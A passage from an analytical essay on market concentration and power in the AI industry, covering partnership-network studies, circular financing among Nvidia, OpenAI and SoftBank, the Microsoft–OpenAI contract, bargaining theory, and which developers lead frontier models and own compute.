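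Cen and colleagues suggest that concentration would look higher if it were measured by revenue instead of the number of ties. That seems likely for chips, where Nvidia's sales are very large. It is less obvious for the network as a whole, because counting a relationship again every month already gives extra weight to the companies that journalists write about most.

### Is concentration rising?

Cen and colleagues also calculated these measures for every three months from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient and the share of the top 10% fell during 2023 and then rose. The number of equal-sized actors also rose. The researchers take all three as signs of growing concentration, and conclude that activity among the largest companies is growing faster than the fringe.

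But a rise in the number of equal-sized actors means that concentration is falling.

All three measures can rise together when many small newcomers arrive. The invented network of two hubs shows this:

| | 10 organisations | 100 organisations | 1,000 organisations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Share of top 10% | 28% | 55% | 55% |
| Equal-sized actors | 5.6 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
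| Joint share of the two hubs | 56% | 51% | 50% |

Every newcomer has one tie, to one of the hubs. The Gini coefficient rises because more organisations have only one tie. The share of ties held by the top 10% rises because that group grows from one organisation to a hundred. But the hubs' share falls, because each new tie counts once for a hub and once for a newcomer.

The number of companies in the real network grew steadily over the period, so this could easily be what happened. The search list may have contributed too. Mistral AI, xAI and DeepSeek started in 2023, so for December 2022 the list included several developers that didn't exist yet. As those companies began to make deals, the ties spread over more of the 36 names.

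Anyone could settle whether the researchers are right about the largest companies by using the public dataset to calculate the combined share of the top five in each quarter. If that share has risen, they are right. So far, their figures show that inequality between hubs and newcomers is growing, and that the network depends slightly less on any particular hub.

### A network without a list of names

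Isada (2025), in *The Network Structure of Big Tech's Inter-Organizational Collaboration on Generative AI*, collected every 2024 article from Dow Jones, the financial news publisher, that mentioned generative AI, and added press releases. He did not search for particular companies, so his results don't depend on which names he chose. He then extracted organisations that the text linked with words such as "partnership", "joint venture" or "alliance", and checked the results by hand. The 3,239 documents contained 1,223 such organisations, with an average of 2.87 partners each.

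| Company | Partners | Share of all tie-ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 157 | 4.5% |
| Amazon Web Services | 73 | 2.1% |
| Google | 59 | 1.7% |
| Amazon.com | 31 | 0.9% |
| Nvidia | 26 | 0.7% |
| Apple | 25 | 0.7% |
| OpenAI | 25 | 0.7% |
| Meta | 20 | 0.6% |

Microsoft and Google are therefore hubs even when the search does not name them. Amazon would be more clearly second if Isada had counted it and its cloud division together.

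He concludes that collaboration is highly concentrated among the big technology companies, but his totals suggest otherwise. The eight companies have 416 partners between them, 12% of the 3,502 counted across all organisations. That total counts each of the 1,751 ties twice, once for each partner. Even if the eight never worked with one another, they would take part in only 416 ties. At least three quarters of the ties therefore involve none of them.

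The HHI confirms this. It is about 0.0044, equivalent to roughly 230 equal-sized organisations, when calculated from the table and the mean and standard deviation that Isada reports for the other organisations. The network of Cen and colleagues has three times as many members, but its HHI is equivalent to 51 equal-sized organisations.

His evidence that the big companies are brokers is better. Only about 8% of the possible ties among their partners exist, compared with 89% for other organisations. Part of this gap arises because the big companies have more partners, and an organisation with 157 partners would need over 12,000 ties among them to reach 100%. But most pairs of Microsoft's partners have no recorded tie.

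The figure of 89% is suspiciously high, probably because some announcements have many members and every pair counts as a tie. This may also explain why the big companies score almost zero on eigenvector centrality, which scores an organisation by the scores of its partners. On this measure, fifteen organisations that all have ties to each other outweigh a hub with 157 separate partners, because the weight of such a group is one less than its size (14), while that of a hub is the square root of its number of partners (12.5). One long list of members could therefore push Microsoft's score to nearly zero. Isada instead infers from the low scores that the big companies compete too fiercely to work with one another.

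These announcements also add many medium-sized organisations to the network, which makes it look less concentrated than it is. Press coverage has the opposite effect because, as Isada points out, journalists cover large platforms more closely than small technical projects. He also notes that a joint advertising campaign counts the same as joint development. His counts are good evidence of which companies are hubs, but only rough evidence of how much they dominate.

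### Signs of decentralisation in Japan

In an earlier study, *Empirical study of changes in the network structure of organisational cooperation*, Isada (2024) collected Japanese news and press releases about AI. He found 1,713 organisations with at least one partner between 2018 and 2020, and 2,097 between 2021 and April 2023.

The 510 organisations that appear in both periods became less important as brokers on average. The share of shortest routes among an organisation's own partners that run through it fell from 91% to 64%. Constraint, which is high when an organisation's partners also work with each other, probably rose, which also suggests less brokerage. The paper's printed figures show constraint falling sharply, but the figure for the first period corresponds to a constraint of 2.9, and the measure can't go much above 1, so a minus sign is probably missing.

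Isada reads this as a trend towards decentralisation. But averages over 510 organisations are a poor guide to the few at the top, where he found hardly any change. Microsoft, Google and Amazon had huge networks in both periods, as did Japanese technology groups such as NTT, NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu, and the carmakers Toyota and Nissan. The change came from banks, trading houses, advertising agencies and start-ups, which built networks of their own.

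This is similar to the most plausible reading of the global data, which is that many newcomers have joined but the hubs are the same as before. But the Japanese data end in April 2023, before most of the large generative AI deals, and Japan has strong industrial groups that many countries lack.

### Circular financing

Investment and supply deals often link the same two companies. When a supplier invests in a customer and the customer spends the money on the supplier's products, analysts call this circular financing.

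*AI 순환 거래란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) traces the money in a well-documented case, the data centre that OpenAI plans to use in Ohio, based partly on a filing by Nvidia.

| From | To | What the first party provides | What it gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bondholders | SoftBank | Loans, September 2026 | Interest |
| SoftBank | OpenAI | $10 billion, 1 October 2026 | A larger stake in OpenAI |
| OpenAI | SB Energy, part of the SoftBank group | Rent | The site, power and buildings |
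| OpenAI | Nvidia | Payment for chips | Chips |
| Nvidia | OpenAI's landlord | A guarantee of up to $105 billion | A site where it is the only chip supplier |

SoftBank gets some of its investment back as rent, and Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI, whose rent it has guaranteed. Nvidia also owns shares in OpenAI, so it gains if OpenAI does well. If OpenAI can't pay the rent, Nvidia loses a customer, has to honour the guarantee and sees its OpenAI shares lose value, all at once.

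No one can trace a particular dollar around this loop, because OpenAI also has paying customers, and their money goes into the same accounts as SoftBank's. The AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* asks American authorities to distinguish sound investments from "round-tripping", trades that have no economic substance and only inflate reported results. The Ohio deal doesn't fit that description, because it produces a real data centre with chips, but it could leave a lot of capacity unused if demand for AI is lower than expected.

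The headline figures for such deals are unreliable. The News International's *Is Nvidia's OpenAI financing deal circular risk?* (2026) reports that Nvidia signed a letter of intent in September 2025 to put up to $100 billion into OpenAI's data centres. By February 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was calling that figure "never a commitment". In July the press reported a guarantee of $250 billion. According to Francis's *Is there an AI bubble?*, reported financing totalling $600 billion became a signed guarantee of $105 billion in August. In Cen and colleagues' dataset, 31 documents from February 2026 describe Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, with amounts from about $20 billion to $100 billion. A network that counts ties does not use the amounts, so it at least avoids this kind of error.

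The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has published the best figures on how common these arrangements are. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) found that 55.2% of the investment that AI firms received between 2021 and 2025 came from other AI firms. In 16.1% of the deals between AI firms, the investor was also the target's supplier or customer. These circular deals made up 46.4% of the value of all deals between AI firms, so the average circular deal was about four and a half times as large as the average non-circular one. If the 55.2% also refers to value, about a quarter of all the money invested in AI firms came from AI firms that were also their suppliers or customers.

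Counting deals therefore understates how much of the money moves among companies that already do business with one another. By value, AI investment is probably considerably more concentrated than the 83 equal-sized actors in the table of ties suggest.

Companies have ordinary reasons for such deals. Frost and colleagues mention that companies need to secure scarce inputs, and that a supplier may know more about a customer's prospects than an outside investor does. Huang has argued that Nvidia's investments bring in returns as well as sales. 财联社's *英伟达7500亿美元AI交易引争议，“循环融资”风险再受关注* (2026) reports that he called the charge of circularity ridiculous in the case of CoreWeave, a data-centre company, because Nvidia's money was a small part of what CoreWeave would need to raise.

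That defence is fair for a small stake in a company with many other investors, but weaker for a guarantee of up to $105 billion, which presumably exists because OpenAI's own promise to pay was not enough. Nvidia's holdings in other companies also grew from $35.1 billion in January 2026 to $93.9 billion in July, by Lee's count.

Nvidia isn't the only supplier to do this. Google agreed to guarantee Anthropic's rent at five data-centre sites, which Cailian Press (财联社) says helped Anthropic obtain the equivalent of $35 billion in loans. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes a simpler loop in which Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which buys Amazon's cloud services and Trainium chips.

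A closed loop in a network of deals doesn't prove circular financing. Cen and colleagues give this example of a cyclical relationship: Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi; G42 helped found the investment firm MGX; MGX invested in OpenAI; and OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft. But documents already named G42 as a founder of MGX in March 2024, a month before Microsoft's investment, and $1.5 billion is less than 1% of what OpenAI committed to spend. All four ties are real, but there is no sign that Microsoft's investment funded OpenAI's purchases.

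### Why patents and deals have different hubs

| Record | Organisations | Leading hubs | Equal-sized actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint AI patents, 2020–2024 | 500 | Huawei, Samsung, KAIST | 101 |
| News about generative AI, 2024 | 1,223 | Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Google | about 230 |
| Web documents about deals, 2022–2026 | 3,677 | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic | 51 |

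None of the three patent hubs is a leading hub in deals. Much of the difference comes from what each organisation exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic need enormous amounts of money and computing and sell access to their models, so they make deals constantly. They hold few patents and have little reason to share them. KAIST, as a university, shares inventions with companies but doesn't sell them chips or cloud services. American companies also have legal reasons to own their patents alone, which keeps Google and Microsoft out of the centre of the patent network.

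Cen and colleagues searched in English from San Francisco, and most of their documents are in English. Huawei was on their list of 36 names but is not among the top fifteen. This may be partly because American export controls cut it off from many of the other companies on the list, but a search in Chinese would almost certainly find partners that an English one misses. Samsung was not on the list, so its low position in deals is not evidence that it made few.

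The two networks also cover different kinds of AI. The patent classes are weighted towards cameras, phones, speech and control systems, whereas the deal network is built outwards from developers of large models. Samsung could be central to the first kind of AI and marginal to the second, so the networks could place it differently without either being wrong.

Google and Microsoft have the strongest claim to be hubs of AI in general. They lead in deals, are prominent in news that Isada collected without a list of names, and have each published research with thousands of partner organisations. The evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are hubs comes mostly from a search that began with them. OpenAI had only 25 partners in the 2024 news, and Anthropic is not in Isada's table.

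Nvidia ranks second when ties include investments and sales, but fifth, with 26 partners, when they include only cooperation, because most of its customers simply buy its chips. TSMC is an even clearer example of how counting ties can understate a company's importance. It has fewer than a quarter as many semiconductor ties as Nvidia, yet Nvidia relies on it to manufacture its most advanced chips.

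## When does a central position give an organisation power over others?

An organisation can also be the opposite of TSMC, with hundreds of partners that would hardly be affected if it closed. Inferring power from ties requires knowing why one organisation would give way to another, which maps of joint patents, papers and deals don't show.

### Power as dependence

The usual starting point comes from sociology. In 1962 Richard Emerson, in *Power-Dependence Relations*, defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. He argued that this power equals B's dependence on A:

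power of A over B = dependence of B on A.

An organisation depends more on a supplier when it has a greater need for what the supplier provides, and less when it could easily get the same thing elsewhere. An AI developer may need a lot of computing power without depending on any particular cloud company, if it could quickly rent similar chips from several others.

By this definition, power belongs to a relationship rather than to an organisation. Microsoft can have a lot of power over a start-up that runs on its cloud and very little over Google. If two companies badly need each other, their power doesn't cancel out, because each can extract concessions from the other.

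Emerson described four ways a relationship can become more equal when B depends on A more than A depends on B. B can learn to want less of what A supplies, or find another source. A can come to want more from B, or lose its own alternatives to B. Most of these changes do not appear on a collaboration map. If B finds another supplier, the map shows a new tie for B but no change in A's position.

Cen and colleagues treat supply ties as dependencies, but a supply tie meets only half of Emerson's definition of dependence. It shows that B buys from A, but not whether B could have bought from someone else, because a supplier that B has never used has no tie to B.

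### Brokers and the gaps between their partners

*Structural Holes*, a 1992 book by the sociologist Ronald Burt, describes another way that position can give power. A structural hole is a missing link between two parties that could be useful to each other. A broker with ties to both hears news from each side before the other does. It can also play them off against each other or charge for bringing them together. The broker's advantage ends when the two parties make contact directly, and shrinks when a second broker offers the same service.

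Burt measured how little room an organisation has for brokerage with an index called constraint:

cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₕ pᵢₕpₕⱼ)²,

where pᵢⱼ is the share of i's ties that go to partner j, and the inner sum adds the indirect ties to j through shared partners h. In the invented network of ten organisations, hub A has five partners with no ties among themselves, so its constraint is 5 × (1/5)² = 0.2. Each small partner has one tie and a constraint of 1.

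Isada found almost the same numbers in the 2024 news about generative AI. Average constraint was 0.20 for the eight big technology companies and 0.95 for everyone else. He concludes that the big companies' position gives them disproportionate influence over collaboration in the field.

That goes further than his data allow. A supermarket has thousands of customers who have never met, and its power over them depends on whether there is another supermarket nearby. Many of Microsoft's unconnected partners are probably like those customers. A hospital and a bank that both buy AI tools from Microsoft may have nothing to offer each other, in which case Microsoft gains no power from their being unconnected.

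Microsoft is a broker between OpenAI and the businesses that use OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. How much Microsoft can gain from this position depends on whether OpenAI and those businesses have another way to reach each other.

### A bargaining example

Suppose one cloud provider can supply three AI developers. Each developer can make a product worth $1 billion with the provider's computing, and nothing without it. The provider earns nothing without a developer.

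The **Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is one way to estimate how they would split the money. It gives each party the average of what it adds to the group. Imagine that the parties arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with the increase in value when it arrives:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where n is the number of parties, S is the set that arrived before i, v(S) is the value that S can create by itself, and the sum runs over all n! possible orders.

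If the provider has room for only one developer, the group can create a value of 1 once it includes the provider and at least one developer. The provider arrives first in a quarter of the orders and adds 1 in all the others, so its Shapley value is 3/4. A developer adds 1 only if the provider arrives first and that developer arrives second, so each developer's Shapley value is 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12.

If the provider has room for all three, it adds 1 for every developer already present. The number already present is equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so the provider's value is 3/2. Each developer adds 1 if the provider is already there, which is half the time, so each developer's value is 1/2. The provider now earns twice as much in total, but it gets only half of each product's value instead of three quarters.

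Adding a second provider with room for everyone raises each developer's value to 2/3, because a developer then adds 1 unless it arrives before both providers. Each provider is left with 1/2 in total.

| Providers | Room at each provider | Value of each provider | Value of each developer | Providers' share of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | One developer | 3/4 | 1/12 | 75% |
| One | Two developers | 5/4 | 1/4 | 62.5% |
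| One | Three developers | 3/2 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Two | One developer | 13/20 | 7/30 | 65% |
| Two | Three developers | 1/2 | 2/3 | 33% |

If a tie means that two organisations could do business, a lone provider has a degree of 3 whatever its capacity, so its degree can't explain why its share falls from 75% to 50%. The share falls because capacity becomes less scarce. A map of signed contracts would be even more misleading. A provider with room for one developer would have one tie and a provider with room for three would have three, so the provider with the better terms would look less central.

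The lone provider makes more total profit by expanding, so in this example it has no reason to keep computing scarce, even if scarcity would give it more power over each partner.

Shapley values also understate how far open bidding can shift value to one side. If three developers bid for a single place, each can offer almost the full value of its product, and nearly everything goes to the provider. The same happens with two providers that have one place each, because one developer is still left out and will keep bidding. Two providers with room for everyone would undercut each other until the developers kept nearly everything. A second supplier may therefore do little to lower prices unless it brings enough capacity to end the shortage.

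Cloud computing was in short supply for at least part of the AI boom. Foley (2025) reports that Microsoft lacked the capacity to meet demand in October 2025, and that its executives expected the shortage to last beyond June 2026.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion. According to *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI*, a Common Wealth report by Cecilia Rikap, part of Microsoft's funding came as credit for computing on Azure, where OpenAI then trained and ran its models. In return, Microsoft got privileged access to the models. It invested another $2 billion before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and committed $10 billion more after ChatGPT's success.

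By 2023 OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its computing and much of its money. Yet Microsoft did not expect OpenAI's board to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November. According to Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*, Microsoft's chief executive was reportedly furious. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to leave with him. Altman returned to OpenAI five days after his dismissal, and Microsoft received a non-voting seat on the board.

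Microsoft couldn't prevent the decision, but it probably helped to reverse it by offering OpenAI's employees jobs. Few other companies could have made a comparable offer, since the staff would have needed a lot of computing power to continue their work.

The contract changed substantially in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit business. PYMNTS's *Microsoft’s AI Bet Keeps Paying Off Across Cloud, Copilot and Code* reported at the time that Microsoft's stake was 27%. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it take OpenAI's new cloud orders before OpenAI could place them elsewhere. Directions on Microsoft (2026) describes the October terms, and Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April 2026.

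| | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's computing | OpenAI promises to spend $250 billion on Azure but can also buy elsewhere | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive until OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined level of broad, human-like ability | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
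| Sales through other clouds | Restricted by Microsoft's exclusive rights | Allowed for all products, though they normally launch first on Azure |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue, with an end linked to AGI | The same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, whatever the technology does |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue | None |

Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) puts OpenAI's revenue share at 20%. Neither company's announcement gives the size of the cap on these payments, so outsiders can't work out how much OpenAI paid to end the exclusivity.

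OpenAI's bargaining position had improved in February. Amazon agreed that month to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. The deal also enlarged OpenAI's existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud. In March Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over the deal. In April OpenAI's chief revenue officer complained in a memo that the Microsoft partnership limited its reach among business customers, and later that month Microsoft gave up exclusivity.

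This fits Emerson's account well. When OpenAI found another source of money and computing, Microsoft became less able to overcome OpenAI's resistance. Microsoft exchanged some control over OpenAI for more predictable money and access. It stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and a disputed claim of AGI can no longer cut off its income.

### Who depends on whom now?

OpenAI's right to buy elsewhere hasn't reduced what it pays Microsoft. Microsoft's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), records $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, an average of about $6 billion a quarter. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the figure was $10 billion, or about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, in the next quarter, the first full one after exclusivity ended.

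A network that weighted ties by money would therefore show OpenAI becoming more dependent on Microsoft just as OpenAI's contract gave it more freedom. Spending shows how much OpenAI uses Microsoft, but to judge dependence we also need to know what OpenAI would do if Microsoft raised its prices.

Microsoft has a lot to lose too. In one year it recorded nearly twice as much revenue from OpenAI as the $13 billion it has committed to invest there in total, though this isn't profit, because supplying the computing costs money. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming* puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI sales at about 70%, assuming those sales kept growing at the rate Microsoft last disclosed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI also accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's commercial backlog, the value of signed contracts not yet fulfilled, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's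 commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*.

While computing is scarce, Microsoft probably depends on OpenAI less than these figures suggest. If OpenAI left, Microsoft could rent the same chips to customers it currently has to turn away, though it could not replace the revenue share. If demand for AI fell, Microsoft would find it much harder to replace OpenAI's orders, which could give OpenAI more power over Microsoft even if their contracts did not change.

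Microsoft has been building alternatives as well. It owns part of Anthropic and reported a $3.2 billion gain on that investment for the quarter to June (Microsoft, 2026). It also develops its own models, called MAI, and has begun selling them to business customers such as the advertising group WPP.

### Nvidia and its customers' chips

Nvidia has power because its customers need huge numbers of chips that few other companies make. Isada describes it as the main supplier among the few that make chips powerful enough for generative AI. Microsoft alone spent $37.5 billion on infrastructure in the last quarter of 2025. According to The Decoder, about two thirds of that, or $25 billion, went on processors, though not all of them came from Nvidia.

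The main threat to Nvidia comes from its largest customers. Amazon designs one chip, Trainium, to train models and another, Inferentia, to run them. Google has its own AI chips, called TPUs. Microsoft designs chips too, and in April it mentioned work with OpenAI on future ones.

As in the bargaining example, a second source can improve a buyer's terms even if the buyer never uses it. Amazon can negotiate harder with Nvidia if it could plausibly run more of its business on its own Trainium chips. Grogan argues that Nvidia is more exposed to competition in chips for running models than in chips for training them, because customers who run models care most about the cost of each answer. This is plausible, but he gives no prices to support it.

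However, customers can reduce their dependence only so far by designing their own chips. Developers have written a lot of software for Nvidia's chips, and moving it takes time and skilled engineers. A company that designs its own chip still needs a manufacturer, often TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's. A small developer can't afford to design a chip. It can rent Amazon's Trainium chips, but then it depends less on Nvidia and more on Amazon.

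Nvidia guaranteed OpenAI's rent in Ohio in return for being the site's only chip supplier. It may be using its wealth to keep competitors out, or it may have to offer more than chips because its customers now have a choice. Nvidia's profit on each chip would help distinguish between these explanations. If that profit stays high while customers' own chips improve, the alternatives aren't giving buyers much leverage.

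### Rikap's case for control without ownership

Rikap argues in the Common Wealth report that large technology companies can control other organisations without buying them. She compares this to a franchise, in which a brand's owner sets the rules for businesses it doesn't own and takes a share of their sales. OpenAI's 20% payments to Microsoft look rather like a franchise fee.

In her account, a minority stake gives a large company early access to a start-up's technology, direct contact with its founders and a chance to steer its research. Cloud credits tie the start-up more closely to the company that issued them, because it can't spend them anywhere else. Once a start-up has built its product on one company's cloud, it becomes an "endless rent payer" that uses tools whose workings it never sees.

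Rikap's best example of one organisation steering another is her claim that Microsoft pushed OpenAI to stop work on more advanced models and turn an existing one into ChatGPT. If she is right, Microsoft changed what its partner built, which is much stronger evidence of power than owning a stake in OpenAI or collaborating with it. But OpenAI released the more advanced GPT-4 only a few months after ChatGPT, so any interruption was probably short.

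Rikap's figures are less convincing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied two thirds of the $27 billion that AI start-ups raised in 2023, or about $18 billion. Microsoft's $10 billion commitment to OpenAI and Amazon's first $4 billion commitment to Anthropic could account for most of that, so the total is weak evidence about the hundreds of smaller start-ups. Rikap also counts 2,374 companies that offer a single service on Amazon's cloud marketplace, and treats companies that sell only computing services there as completely dependent on big technology companies. But a company that sells a service through Amazon may also sell it through Microsoft or from its own website.

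The largest AI developers have been able to use competition between suppliers to their advantage. Amazon and Google both fund Anthropic and supply it with computing, and Microsoft is also a shareholder. In March 2026 Grogan sorted the industry into blocs, with OpenAI in Microsoft's, and called the developers' reliance on their cloud partners an "existential structural condition". Seven weeks later OpenAI was free to sell its products on any cloud. It still needs vast amounts of computing, but that does not mean it has to rely on Microsoft for it.

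Large technology companies haven't prevented the AI companies they fund from becoming major rivals either. OpenAI competes with Microsoft for business customers, and Anthropic's models compete with Google's. Both cases count against Rikap's suggestion that minority stakes hold back potential rivals.

Microsoft's accounts are also evidence against full control of OpenAI. Under the accounting rules described in its annual report, Microsoft would have to include OpenAI in its own accounts if it had both the power to direct OpenAI's most important activities and a significant share in its gains or losses. Microsoft doesn't include it, and reports a stake of about 25%, not the 49% in Rikap's report. Leaving OpenAI out is Microsoft's own judgement, and a company has good reason to keep a partner's losses out of its accounts, so this evidence isn't decisive. A company can also have considerable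 influence over another without meeting the accounting test.

Partners benefit from these arrangements too. Rikap accepts that rented computing makes it easier to start a company, because the founders don't have to build a data centre. Rikap and Lundvall cite earlier research which found that networks with a leading firm grow faster and benefit all their members more, though they object that it neglects how the members divide the gains. Grogan's figures show Anthropic's valuation rising from $4.1 billion in April 2022 to $380 billion in February 2026. Amazon valued its stake at $60.6 billion, so most of the gain went to others. Grogan thinks that investors who were also suppliers inflated these valuations, which would make the benefit smaller than it looks.

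But an organisation can have power over a partner that benefits from working with it, since partners usually depend on an organisation because it is useful to them. In the bargaining example, a developer that faces one provider with a single place expects to gain 1/12, which is better than nothing, but the provider still dictates most of the terms.

Rikap's argument is therefore much stronger for small companies than for OpenAI or Anthropic. She acknowledges that larger organisations can look for alternatives. Amazon was willing to offer OpenAI up to $50 billion, but nobody will make a similar offer to a ten-person start-up whose software runs on only one cloud. A hub with little power over its most famous partner can still have a great deal over hundreds of lesser-known ones.

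### What to check before calling a hub powerful

Disputes are probably the best evidence, since Emerson defined power by the resistance it can overcome. But they are rare, and many are settled privately. The other checks need contracts, prices or interviews with the partner, and a researcher should do them separately for each important relationship.

| What to observe | What would suggest that the hub has power |
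| --- | --- |
| Other sources available to the partner | None has enough capacity at a similar price |
| Cost of switching | The partner would lose months of work or have to rewrite its software |
| Contract terms | The partner must buy only from the hub, or must offer it every new order first |
| Cost to the hub if the partner left | Low, because other customers are waiting |
| Changes in price | The hub can raise its prices without losing many customers |
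| Decisions about products and research | The partner drops its own plans at the hub's request |
| Disputes | The partner gives way and gets little in return |
| Attempts to leave | Partners try to find other suppliers and fail |

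## Is the ability to build the strongest models confined to a few developers, and how dangerous is that?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent their chips and rely on investors, but they can build the most capable AI models, which most of their suppliers can't. Since March 2023, only three developers have held the record for the strongest public model: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The record is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score.

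### Who leads, and for how long

The record for the highest score on the index passed from one developer to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every three months. Competition was less open than the number of changes suggests, because OpenAI held the record for 80% of the period, Anthropic for 15% and Google DeepMind for only 39 days in total. Some new records also beat the previous one by less than the index can reliably detect. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the record in June 2026 with 162.5 points, against 161.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, but the 90% confidence interval for Fable 5's score runs from 159 to 166.

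The top two have stayed close since then. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 164, with Fable 5.1 ahead on software engineering. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that by late November their successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, had the two highest scores on the index. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), a separate test of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first but rates it poorly on software engineering.

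The leading developers also compete on price. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* that Anthropic priced its November models 20% below GPT-6 Astra. A company with a secure monopoly would have little reason to do that.

Other developers have sometimes come very close to the record. The table compares it with the best score of any developer outside the three.

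| Date | Record | Best score outside the three | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 January 2025 | 142.7 (OpenAI's o1) | 139.7 (DeepSeek-R1) | 3.0 |
| 9 July 2025 | 147.5 (OpenAI's o3-pro) | 146.9 (xAI's Grok 4) | 0.6 |
| 31 December 2025 | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 8.2 |
| 30 April 2026 | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 152.6 (Meta's Muse Spark) | 9.1 |
| 2 August 2026 | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) | 157.3 (Moonshot's Kimi K3) | 5.2 |

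SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, describes a similar cycle in the gap between closed and open models. A leading developer discovers something and jumps ahead, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. The exact gaps are uncertain because Epoch AI recalculates its scores from time to time. In its earlier figures, Muse Spark had 155.1 points and GPT-5.5 Pro had 159.4, which would make the April gap about 4 points instead of 9.

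### How far behind are open-weight models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's permission, so these models determine how long a capability stays with a few developers. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points. These two figures don't fit together well, because the record has been rising by about 14 points a year, which makes 8 points nearly seven months of progress. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, had a score that closed models first passed five months earlier, in November 2025.

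The delay is similar or somewhat longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the British government's AI safety institute estimates it at four to seven months. In October 2025, Epoch AI's overall estimate was three months. Open models have therefore kept pace with the frontier over the past year without catching up, and Grogan's claim that they have reached frontier performance is too strong.

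### Who has the compute?

A few companies own most AI chips, but they are mostly not the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owns about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself.

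Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, each frontier developer was using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents.

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
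| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The three developers with the most compute are the three that have held the record, so compute clearly matters. But Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and has never held it. Amazon and Microsoft own huge numbers of chips, yet Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes their own laboratories as much less advanced than Google's and Meta's.

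Frontier developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, so a newcomer with enough money could still rent a great deal of it. That may become harder within a few years if these developers' use of compute keeps growing faster than the total supply. OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025.

### What a frontier model costs

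Published estimates of the cost of a single training run are out of date. Those Grogan collects rise from about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019 to $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He also cites research in which the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold each year. At that rate, a run in late 2026 would cost a little over $2 billion. The trend isn't smooth, though, since GPT-5 used less computing for its first stage of training than GPT-4.5 did.

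A company that wanted to join the leaders would need far more than the cost of one training run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that laboratories use most of their compute for experiments rather than training the final model. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to running its models for users. If the split is the same in 2026, OpenAI will spend around $25 billion on compute for research and training.

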